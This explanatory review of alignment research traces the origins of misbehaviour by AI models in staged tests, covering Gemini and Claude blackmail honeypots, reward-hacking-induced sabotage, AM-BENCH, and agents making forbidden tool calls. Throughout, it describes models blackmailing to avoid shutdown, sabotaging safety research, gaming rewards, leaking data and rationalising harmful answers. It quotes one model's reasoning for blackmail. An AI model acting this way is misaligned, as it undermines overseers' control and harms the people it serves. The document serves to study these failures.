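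Companies disagree about how much RL contributes to safety, but OpenAI's result doesn't contradict the Gemini result because the two companies tested different changes. Google measured what its existing later stages added after SFT, while OpenAI measured the effect of adding rewards chosen for good behavior to its usual RL.

RL can also make a model worse. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on tasks where cheating earned rewards. Learning to cheat led to broader misbehavior. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, this misbehavior, which included attempts to sabotage safety research, began at about the same point in training as the cheating. Nobody had rewarded the sabotage. This is emergent misalignment, as in the insecure-code experiments, but it came from rewards for cheating instead of examples written to be harmful.

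The timing alone doesn't prove that learning to cheat caused the wider misalignment. A better test is to change what the cheating means. Inoculation prompting does this by instructing the model to misbehave during training, so that the misbehavior becomes a sign of obedience, like writing insecure code on request. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that an intervention of this kind reduced the wider misalignment. When they instead tried conventional safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic ones, so a researcher who ran only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

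### Who wrote the examples

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing bad examples from the SFT data is often a poor way to remove bad behavior, which is surprising if SFT matters as much as Google DeepMind thinks. The team studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini: expressing distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and committing blackmail in a highly contrived test.

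To find the source of these traits, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, paired them with different sets of answers, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. One set was the original one from Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each.

Flash still resorted to blackmail and got confused about dates when it was trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's data. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same, so the difference came from the answers. When Kimi or GLM was the teacher, Flash's scores also moved toward the teacher's. Distress, however, didn't depend much on who wrote the answers, and it fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts.

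Olmo doesn't commit blackmail, probably because it isn't capable enough, and it almost never notices the opportunity. Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often after training on Olmo's data, which could explain some of the drop in blackmail. But this version of Flash was also the least likely to commit blackmail when it did notice.

The team then mixed the two sets of answers. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini or Olmo had played a role in its answer, and these turned out to matter a great deal for blackmail:

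| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does Flash blackmail? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, because the team removed the prompts | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts got rid of the behavior, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The result was the same for confusion about dates, using the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date.

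A claim to have removed a feature is ambiguous, because developers can either delete the training examples for it or replace them with others. If they delete the examples, the model's behavior in those cases depends on the rest of its training, whereas replacements teach it a different behavior. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o had the same ambiguity, since its developers removed refusals and also rewarded it for answering everything.

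Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for why filters fail and hasn't settled on one. One is that mild forms of the behavior may get past the filter. Another, suggested by the persona selection model, is that the model may infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would write them. The team found evidence against a third, subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes on a trait through apparently unrelated data to a student that started from the same initial weights. The traits transferred even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

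*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar problem with agents. Dixit had models generate about 1,000 trajectories (records of an agent's tool calls on a task) that contained no written reasoning. She fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on them, then measured how often it leaked confidential information in a staged scenario.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
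| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Trajectories with harmful actions, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with the harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |

The harmful actions included slowing down or stopping other programs' processes. Deleting these actions from the trajectories made almost no difference. Training on trajectories that were harmless from the start led to fewer leaks than training on the filtered ones, so something else in the filtered trajectories must have affected the model. Dixit suggests it was the wording or order of the tool calls, but she hasn't tested either.

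Even the harmless trajectories more than doubled the leak rate. The ToolACE result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on tool use accounts for a little of this increase. Claude and Gemini wrote trajectories for the same tasks under the same instructions, so the gap in leak rates, 11.0 against 15.5 percent, suggests that the choice of writer matters. Claude also judged the results, but Dixit found a similar gap when Gemini judged them. The evidence is thin, because each rate comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt and the confidence intervals for the two writers nearly overlap. Blackmail stayed below 3 percent for every model and tests for scheming found none, so the damage was fairly specific to leaking.

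These results complicate the Gemini comparison, because a developer can skip RL for a new model but still train it on answers from an older model that has been through RL. Google DeepMind points out that once a teacher model has a behavior, for example from RL, it's easier to pass that behavior on to later models. The experiment with Olmo's prompts shows that a production Gemini model can pass traits to another Gemini model through SFT. It doesn't show that the teacher got those traits from RL, or how much of Gemini's good behavior originated this way. To find out, Google could have a model with no RL in its history write the SFT answers, then repeat the comparison.

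### Tracing behavior to single examples

Training-data attribution is a way to look for the examples responsible for a behavior without retraining the model for each one. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if its developers removed an example or gave it more weight. Researchers have adapted it to large language models, and some now trace the effects of examples on particular parts of a network as well as on its outputs.

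Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied the idea to refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. They chose 75 internal features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts and used them to predict how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't." The weights in their formula are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X records how active each feature is on each prompt, Y is the log-probability of a refusal, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights from getting too large. The result, W, has one weight for each feature. The researchers then trained the model for a single step on one example and calculated how much the weights changed:

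influence of example i = ΔWᵢ · W

A positive number means that the example strengthened the model's existing pattern of refusals, and a negative number means that it weakened it.

They did this for 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many examples affected several features at once, and some had their largest effect on a feature they weren't meant to change. Retraining without examples of that kind improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. This is better evidence than the influence scores alone because the researchers actually removed the examples.

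The formula is only a rough substitute for the model, though. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0 percent of the time. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Habibi and colleagues started from a model that Meta had already post-trained, so their scores show how new examples would change its refusals, not which of Meta's examples taught it to refuse.

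Google DeepMind raises another problem, which a more accurate formula would not solve. Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. If any large enough part of the data would produce the behavior, removing a few examples changes nothing, so every example appears to have no influence. Gemini's blackmail may be such a case, because almost every group of Gemini answers that the team added to Olmo's data raised the rate of blackmail, including a group of just 89 answers to prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused.

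## How Anthropic traced blackmail in tests to a gap in training

Gemini isn't the only model that has blackmailed someone in a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reported that models from many companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs. A longer post on the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), describes how the company looked for the cause.

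In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it with the company leaders' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. In one reasoning sample, a model called blackmail an ethical gray area but favored it because being shut down would permanently end its service to American interests.

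The blackmail test is a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues also used two others, in which the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic pretrained both models before it published the blackmail results, so their pretraining data could not have included discussion of the tests.

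Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations. The first was that Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged this kind of behavior. The second was that other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalized badly. The third was that the safety training didn't cover the situation. Nearly all of it consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chat. Under this explanation, a model acting as an agent would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a story like this one. The researchers now think the third explanation is largely right.

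### Training on near copies of the tests

Training Claude on scenarios much like the tests helped only a little. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, each with an assistant that has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They collected responses, used an AI judge to keep those in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. The misalignment rate, averaged over the three honeypots, fell from 22 to 15 percent.

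Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude extra instructions for writing the responses, telling it to think carefully about its role, work openly and respect rules. Claude still turned down the unethical option, but it spent more of each response on its ethical obligations. The researchers removed the instructions before training on the responses. Training on responses written with the best set of instructions brought the rate down to about 3 percent.

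In the most surprising dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and says that operations staff and executives should help decide. It suggests letting small, reversible measures run automatically but requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near copies. The researchers write in their introduction that the rate fell to zero, but their later figures imply about 1 percent.

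| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned runs, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, ordinary good responses (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near copies, responses with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the user's prompt | 2% |
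| Advice, without the step that rewrites the response | 19% |

The bottom row is the most informative. To make the advice data, Claude first drafted each response under an instruction to follow its constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then reread the conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Something in the rewritten responses mattered a great deal, because without the rewriting, training on the advice did little better than no extra training. So training a model on discussions of ethical dilemmas isn't enough, even when those discussions are deliberate attempts at good advice.

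Kutasov and colleagues think the drop from 15 to 3 percent came from the reasons given in the responses, because a model learns more from an explanation of why an action is right than from the action alone. The result supports them, since the assistant behaves well in both datasets. But the instructions used to produce the better responses also told Claude to oppose deception and to leave the final decision to humans. The responses may have taught deference as much as ethical reasoning, and deference alone would stop a model from blackmailing the person about to shut it down.

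Training on near copies improved the honeypot scores but not the scores on a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

Anthropic reports that its models have had perfect scores on the blackmail test since Haiku 4.5, and Jan Leike dates the improvement from Sonnet 4.5. The company trained both models on near copies of the test, so their scores are poor evidence of good conduct in general. Later models' scores are better evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that a perfect score on a finite set of tests doesn't rule out harmful conduct in other situations.

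### Changing what the model expects of an AI

If Claude was falling back on pretraining, its behavior should depend on whether it sees itself as Claude. To test this, the researchers gave the AI in the research-sabotage scenario other names, chosen at random. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under those names, although it still misbehaved quite often when the scenario called it Claude. They infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that a different name weakened the model's connection to that character. The models' stated beliefs showed a similar split. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still did so.

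The name experiment counts against the reward explanation. If safety training had taught Claude to blackmail and sabotage, the model should have behaved worse under the name Claude, but it behaved better. The result fits both the spillover explanation and the gap explanation, however. Training for capabilities could have made the model ruthless under every name, and safety training could have partly restrained it only when it was called Claude.

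The researchers next tried to change the model's expectations directly. They prompted a base model to write stories about superintelligent AIs that follow Claude's constitution, without targeting blackmail specifically. They trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model fine-tuned only on the transcripts.

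The effect was larger when the researchers used many more stories and added invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution. This version cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding 12,000 stories about AIs with good "mental health", meaning AIs that set boundaries and handle criticism calmly, cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

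These experiments leave the post-training data unchanged, so they show that changing the documents a model is trained on beforehand can reduce blackmail. They show less clearly what about the documents was responsible. The comparison model was trained on no extra documents, and no model was trained on the same amount of text about something else. Some types of document worked better than others, so the content or format must have mattered to some degree. But Tice and colleagues, and then OpenAI, found that stories about badly behaved AIs could also improve a model's later behavior. Without a similar comparison for Claude, it's hard to say how much of the drop from 65 to 19 percent came from the AIs in the stories behaving well.

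### Tools that the model never needed

According to the gap explanation, the problem is that safety training contained only chat, so the most direct test is to add something other than chat. Kutasov and colleagues did this with RL, starting from the base model behind Sonnet 4. In the original training environments, a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. The researchers kept those requests but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model could call, though none of the tools were useful for answering the request.

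The honeypot scores improved faster with the added material. In their introduction, the researchers say it "substantially" reduced misalignment, but in their results they call the improvement small but significant. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the tools may account for only part of the improvement. But the small effect isn't strong evidence against the gap explanation, because the model was still only chatting with a user. Safety training in which the model actually has to use tools, with nobody watching each step, would fill much more of the supposed gap.

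### From a gap to its source

Kutasov and colleagues give three reasons for preferring the gap explanation. Better safety data greatly reduced the misconduct, better documents reduced it with no change to post-training, and the improvements lasted through RL. But better data and documents could have reduced the misconduct whatever caused it, so the argument against the other two explanations rests mostly on the RL runs.

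For these runs, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model in the Haiku class. The first had ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The second trained on constitution documents before the same fine-tuning. The third and fourth also began with the documents, but the third then trained on high-quality examples of harmless conduct and the fourth on answers to questions about its values. All four then went through the same RL. The versions that were better aligned before RL remained so afterward, and the first version also improved.

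Kutasov and colleagues conclude that neither safety training nor other training caused the problem. The runs support only the half about safety training, because all the RL environments were aimed at harmlessness. If those environments had rewarded blackmail, the blackmail rate should have gone up, but it went down. This is evidence against the reward explanation, but very little evidence about RL on coding or other skills, which the runs didn't include.

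In another run with the same limitation, Anthropic put a Haiku-class model through a scaled-down version of its post-training that focused on alignment data. The misalignment rate fell only slightly and leveled off early. The gap explanation predicts this result for safety training that doesn't cover agents, but the same thing would happen if capabilities training had caused the blackmail and safety training were too weak to undo it.

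The evidence against the reward explanation isn't complete either. When the researchers selected training responses with the preference model, which scores answers in Anthropic's RLHF, the result was even worse than the 15 percent they got with the AI judge. They say the preference model wasn't well calibrated on proper conduct in these scenarios. That flaw probably had few chances to do harm while safety training was nearly all chat, but it is the kind of fault the reward explanation describes.

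Anthropic could test the spillover explanation directly with two copies of the same early model. It would give only one copy its usual capabilities training, then run the blackmail test on both. If that training causes blackmail, only the copy that received it should blackmail often, whereas both should if the cause is a gap in training.

The document experiments include part of this test. Their comparison model had been through pretraining and a small amount of supervised fine-tuning but no RL, and it blackmailed in about 65 percent of runs. A high rate evidently doesn't require a long stretch of RL on capabilities. This result is better evidence for the gap explanation than the persistence of the improvements, although Kutasov and colleagues put more weight on persistence.

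This evidence isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuning transcripts came from Anthropic's production RL. A model that had already been through some RL may have written them and passed on its tendencies. Google DeepMind found this kind of effect in Gemini 3 Flash, which blackmailed after training on answers from another Gemini model but not after training on Olmo's data. Anthropic could check for this by fine-tuning its base model on transcripts from an unrelated source.

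A gap in safety training can explain why misconduct survived, but not where it came from. The reward-hacking experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues had the same gap, because chat-based safety training made a model behave well in chat but not as an agent. But that model's misconduct came from RL that rewarded cheating, not from pretraining. So even conclusive proof that Claude's safety training had a gap wouldn't show that Claude's misconduct came from pretraining.

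### Did stories about evil AI cause it?

When Anthropic announced this work on Twitter, it said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." This claim is more specific than saying that pretraining was responsible, and it attracted criticism. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argues that the research doesn't support it. ("Hyperstition" is another word for self-fulfilling misalignment.) Pretraining also includes a lot of writing about people who commit blackmail, and the model might instead have cast itself as a disgruntled employee who doesn't want to be fired.

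The discussion under the post includes two alternative explanations that fit the same results. In the first, the model treats the scenario as a story and continues the plot. The emails mention an affair and an imminent shutdown, and a story would include those details because a character is going to use them. In the second, RL has given the model a weak drive for power, and the model reasons that blackmail would help it gain power. Under either explanation, training on many stories about admirable AIs could overwhelm the original cause, even if stories about evil AIs did not contribute to the blackmail.

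The critic also notes that ethical advice worked better than stories, which seems odd if stories were the problem. A commenter rightly replies that the best remedy needn't resemble the cause, and that the success of the stories at least shows that pretraining influences this behavior. The comparison between remedies is also less reliable than either side acknowledges, because the advice result is an average over three tests on Sonnet 4, while the 19 percent is for blackmail alone in a model with much less training.

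To test the claim on Twitter, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without stories about evil AIs and see whether it still blackmails people. Tice and colleagues came closest by removing nearly all writing about AI from pretraining. Their base model chose fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but they also removed a lot of other text, and answering such questions is very different from blackmailing someone.

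### Attempts to repeat the lessons in other models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights or training data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their methods mainly on two sizes of model, and that the methods may depend on Anthropic's training system. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They can only guess, for instance, why models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chat. Other researchers have tested the general lessons on open models, with mixed results.

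Giving reasons does help in some very simple cases. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to box its answers to mathematics problems. The model then boxed only 10 percent of its answers to other kinds of questions. When each training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to about 95 percent.

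But they also tried an irrelevant opening, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," which raised the figure to 62.5 percent for reasons they can't explain. Other filler sentences had smaller effects. The stated reason still worked best, but a sentence that gave no reason produced more than half of the gain. Anthropic's reasoned responses differed from the ordinary ones in several ways at once, so a similar effect could have contributed to its results. A comparison with responses of the same length and style but without the ethical content would help rule this out.

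Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried something closer to Anthropic's full method. One of the three works at Anthropic, so the test isn't fully independent. They used documents, example responses and RL to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short constitution. Its five rules included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. One version of the constitution gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests.

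The models learned the cheese preference almost perfectly, but they didn't improve on the tests from *Agentic Misalignment*. Two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third, with rules based on American interests, did so about as often. The choice of reasons made little difference on other tests either. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's method, since Khursheed and colleagues used a much smaller constitution and trained one model on each version. It does show that teaching a model a constitution doesn't automatically make it a safer agent.

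The researchers also tested whether the training lasts by using RL to reward models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8 to 82 percent, while the models trained on a constitution had reached 60 percent. After 120 steps, the constitution-trained models were about as bad as the original. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon." The original model did this before 34 percent of its harmful answers.

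Khursheed and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's improvements may have lasted because the later RL never rewarded the opposite behavior. That is consistent with the view of Kutasov and colleagues, who don't believe their own methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

Later training can also undo good conduct without rewarding anything bad. De la Fuente and Conmy worked with a larger Qwen model that Li and colleagues' method had made less likely to kill someone or copy itself out of the company's control in staged scenarios. Further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase this improvement while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The improvement held up better in models that were also trained on documents about the desired principles before being trained on examples, which gives some support to Anthropic's practice of using both.

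## Varying tools, circumstances and episode length

All of these experiments changed what a model learned. Researchers can also keep its weights fixed and change its situation, by giving it tools, removing its reason to misbehave or letting it work for longer. Such experiments are cheap, and outsiders can run them on commercial models because they only need to send prompts. They test explanations that attribute an assistant's good record to its circumstances. They can't show which part of training makes a model respond to a situation as it does, because every run uses the same trained model.

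### A threat and an opportunity

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests ten models in 35 staged workplace scenarios. Each agent has a job, two or three routine tasks and simulated tools such as email. As it works, it comes across a threat to itself or its goals and an opportunity to respond by misbehaving. In one scenario, an insurance agent called ARGUS reviews the expense claims of Dana Brooks, a senior adjuster who has recommended shutting ARGUS down. It can judge the claims on their merits or delay her reimbursement by flagging them as suspicious without evidence.

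The design comes from the fraud triangle, a criminological theory that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can rationalize the act. The researchers ran each scenario in four versions, with the threat and the opportunity each present or absent, and tested every model 25 times on each version. This full factorial experiment can show whether the effect of the threat depends on the opportunity. GPT-5 mini judged the runs and largely agreed with a human expert on a sample of 105.

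The table shows the misalignment rates for eight of the ten models, with the interaction worked out from the other four columns.

| Model | Both | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% | −7.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 0.7% | +6.1 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% | −3.1 points |
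| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% | +9.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% | −5.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% | +1.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% | +4.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.6 points |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the calculation is:

(62.1 − 34.9) − (34.5 − 0.3) = 27.2 − 34.2 = −7.0 points

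The opportunity adds 34.2 points without a threat and 27.2 points with one, so the two effects are nearly additive. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in more than a third of its runs with only the threat or only the opportunity. If pressure and opportunity were both necessary, as the fraud triangle predicts, the rate would be near zero with either one alone and jump when they were combined.

It could misbehave even without the opportunity because the researchers removed only one way to misbehave. In another scenario, an office agent called ARIA learns that its trial is about to end. In the version with the opportunity, it also learns that an administrator named Lena Ortiz can extend the trial. In the version without it, ARIA isn't told about her but still has email and could lobby someone to keep it running.

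The sign of the interaction also depends on how we measure it. Suppose that the threat and the opportunity were independent causes, each producing misconduct in its own share of runs. Some runs would have both causes but would count only once, so the expected rate would be lower than the sum:

1 − (1 − 0.349) × (1 − 0.345) = 57.4 percent

The actual rate of 62.1 percent is a little higher than that. With the same four figures, the effects overlap slightly on one scale and reinforce each other slightly on the other, so the safest conclusion is that they are roughly separate on average. In single scenarios, the models' rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so the average could combine some scenarios where Gemini needed both conditions with others where either was enough.

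Every model's misconduct rate was close to zero when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of misconduct doesn't arise spontaneously. The agents still had their tools in this version, which is some evidence against crediting good behavior to a lack of tools. But the scoring makes a low rate likely. In ARIA's scenario, for example, the agent counts as misaligned only if it takes a deliberate step to keep itself running, and an agent that doesn't know about the shutdown has no reason to. The judge also checked for only one kind of misconduct in each scenario, so it could have missed others.

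Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best by a wide margin, with only a handful of misaligned runs out of 875 in any version. Neither feature changed its behavior, so neither can explain the low rate. The reason could be safety training, norms learned from human text, or a suspicion that the scenario was a test, and these results can't show which.

In 99.8 percent of its responses, the model showed that it was aware of the threat and the opportunity, recognized that using the opportunity would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. This rules out the explanation that it failed to notice the opportunity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better alignment techniques explain the improvement in recent models, citing Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. They may be right, but the evidence for that comes from Anthropic's training experiments. Getting such evidence from AM-Bench would require testing a copy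 of Sonnet 4.6 that had not received some of its safety training.

The benchmark also offers evidence on whether models behave safely because they lack the capability to misbehave. If so, stronger models should misbehave more often. In the GPT-5.4 family, they misbehaved less often, with rates of 18.5 percent for nano (the smallest model), 14.3 percent for mini and 12.5 percent for the full model. This counts against the explanation as long as OpenAI trained all three in much the same way, which outsiders can't check. The result also covers only simple misconduct that all three could manage, such as sending a misleading email.

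### Harm that tools permit and choices that tools change

Tools can affect safety in two ways, because harm requires both an attempt and the means to carry it out:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Tools raise the second factor almost by definition. They may also change the first, if a model is more willing to act than to give advice. The distinction matters when giving tools to an assistant that has behaved well without them. If tools affect only the second factor, an assistant that was never going to attempt harm should remain safe.

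Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured attempts to break rules separately from the resulting harm. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then asked for things the rules forbade. Software only recorded the forbidden tool calls in some runs and blocked them in others. Blocking reduced leaks of personal information in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted a forbidden call.

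They describe this as a lack of deterrence, but the experiment could hardly have found any. A model learned about the block only when the software rejected one of its calls, and by then that forbidden call had already made the run count as unsafe. The result shows that a safeguard can prevent harm without changing what a model tries to do. The experiment didn't test whether models behave better when they know about the safeguard beforehand.

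The paper's main finding is that models sometimes refuse a request in words but make the forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened in all six models, and there were 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorized. Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound, because the researchers judged refusals by the model's final message. A model that fetched patient records and then decided not to hand them over would count, though it would still have opened records it shouldn't have.

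The instructions that came with the tools made a large difference. Cartagena and Teixeira changed only the end of the system prompt, adding a few sentences that urged caution, a few that encouraged the model to use its tools, or neither. This changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. Developers often tell agents to use their tools proactively. If models misbehave more often as agents than in chat, such instructions may be part of the reason.

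### The same request in chat and with tools

To find out whether tools change a model's choices, researchers have to make the same request with and without them. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came close to this with five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, one with ordinary wording and one that pressured the model to comply. Another model judged whether the chat answers were refusals. For the tool versions, a program checked for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

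Their main measure is how often a model made an unsafe tool call on requests it refused in chat. The table gives this figure for the ordinary wording, along with the rates for all requests.

| Model | All requests: not refused in chat | All requests: unsafe call with tools | Requests refused in chat: unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
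| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column shows that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee safe conduct with tools. Qwen made unsafe calls on about half the requests it had refused in chat. In the other two columns, Mistral, Gemma and Command R made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat, so these results don't show that tools make models less safe in general. The main measure misses this because it leaves out every request that a model answered in chat but handled safely with tools.

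These columns measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be fairly harmless, and a model can avoid an unsafe call because it tends not to use tools or can't use them. Command R called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate of unsafe calls is weak evidence about its judgment.

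Refusals do carry over to some extent. The figures imply that Llama made unsafe calls for about 48 percent of the requests it had answered in chat and 23 percent of those it had refused. The other four models show a gap in the same direction. Some of the mismatches might appear even if tools made no difference, because a model that refuses a request in 80 percent of chats will sometimes refuse in one run and comply in the next. Running the chat version twice would show how many mismatches to expect from this variation alone.

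A bigger problem is that the wording differs too. Only the tool requests name tools, so the experiment adds tools and an invitation to use them at the same time. Cartagena and Teixeira dealt with half of this problem by including requests that state a goal without naming any tool, but they compared words and actions within runs where the model always had tools. They also cite an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues, in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals that the model had refused in chat. People had rewritten those prompts, so the wording changed there as well.

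Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. It was weaker in the tool versions for four of the five models. Restoring it to its level in chat eliminated only some of the unsafe calls, and it did so mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all. The tool versions therefore changed how most of these models processed a request, but the weaker refusal signal explains only part of the unsafe conduct.

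Another way to isolate a tool's effect is to keep the information the same. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) does this for web access by comparing a model that fetches a web page with a tool to one that receives identical content without using a tool. If both become less safe, the content is the cause, and if only the first does, the cause is the act of fetching or the instructions that go with it. Anthropic's experiment with unneeded tool descriptions can't answer this question, because it added the descriptions during training and so changed the model itself.

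### More steps mean more chances to fail

Episode length raises a statistical problem before it raises any question about behavior. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance h of misbehaving at every step, regardless of what came before. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1 percent risk of misbehaving at each step, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is 1 percent over ten steps, 9.5 percent over 100 and 63 percent over 1,000. The chance rises because the agent has more opportunities to misbehave, while its risk at each step stays the same. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls such compounding the textbook explanation for why agents do worse on long tasks.

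A higher failure rate in long episodes is therefore evidence that length changes a model's behavior only if it exceeds the rate that a constant risk per step would produce. If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of ten-step runs, we should expect it to misbehave in about 63 percent of 1,000-step runs even if nothing about it has changed. A rate of 90 percent would be evidence that length matters, since it implies an average risk of about 0.23 percent per step, more than twice the roughly 0.1 percent in the ten-step runs.

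The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that short episodes make an assistant safer. If it fails on average once per 1,000 steps, the expected number of failures is one, whether those steps make up one episode or 1,000 separate ones. Splitting the work makes each conversation look very safe, but the assistant misbehaves just as often per action. Short episodes could still limit the damage from each failure, because the assistant carries nothing over into a new conversation. Resetting an oracle after every question was meant to limit damage in this way.

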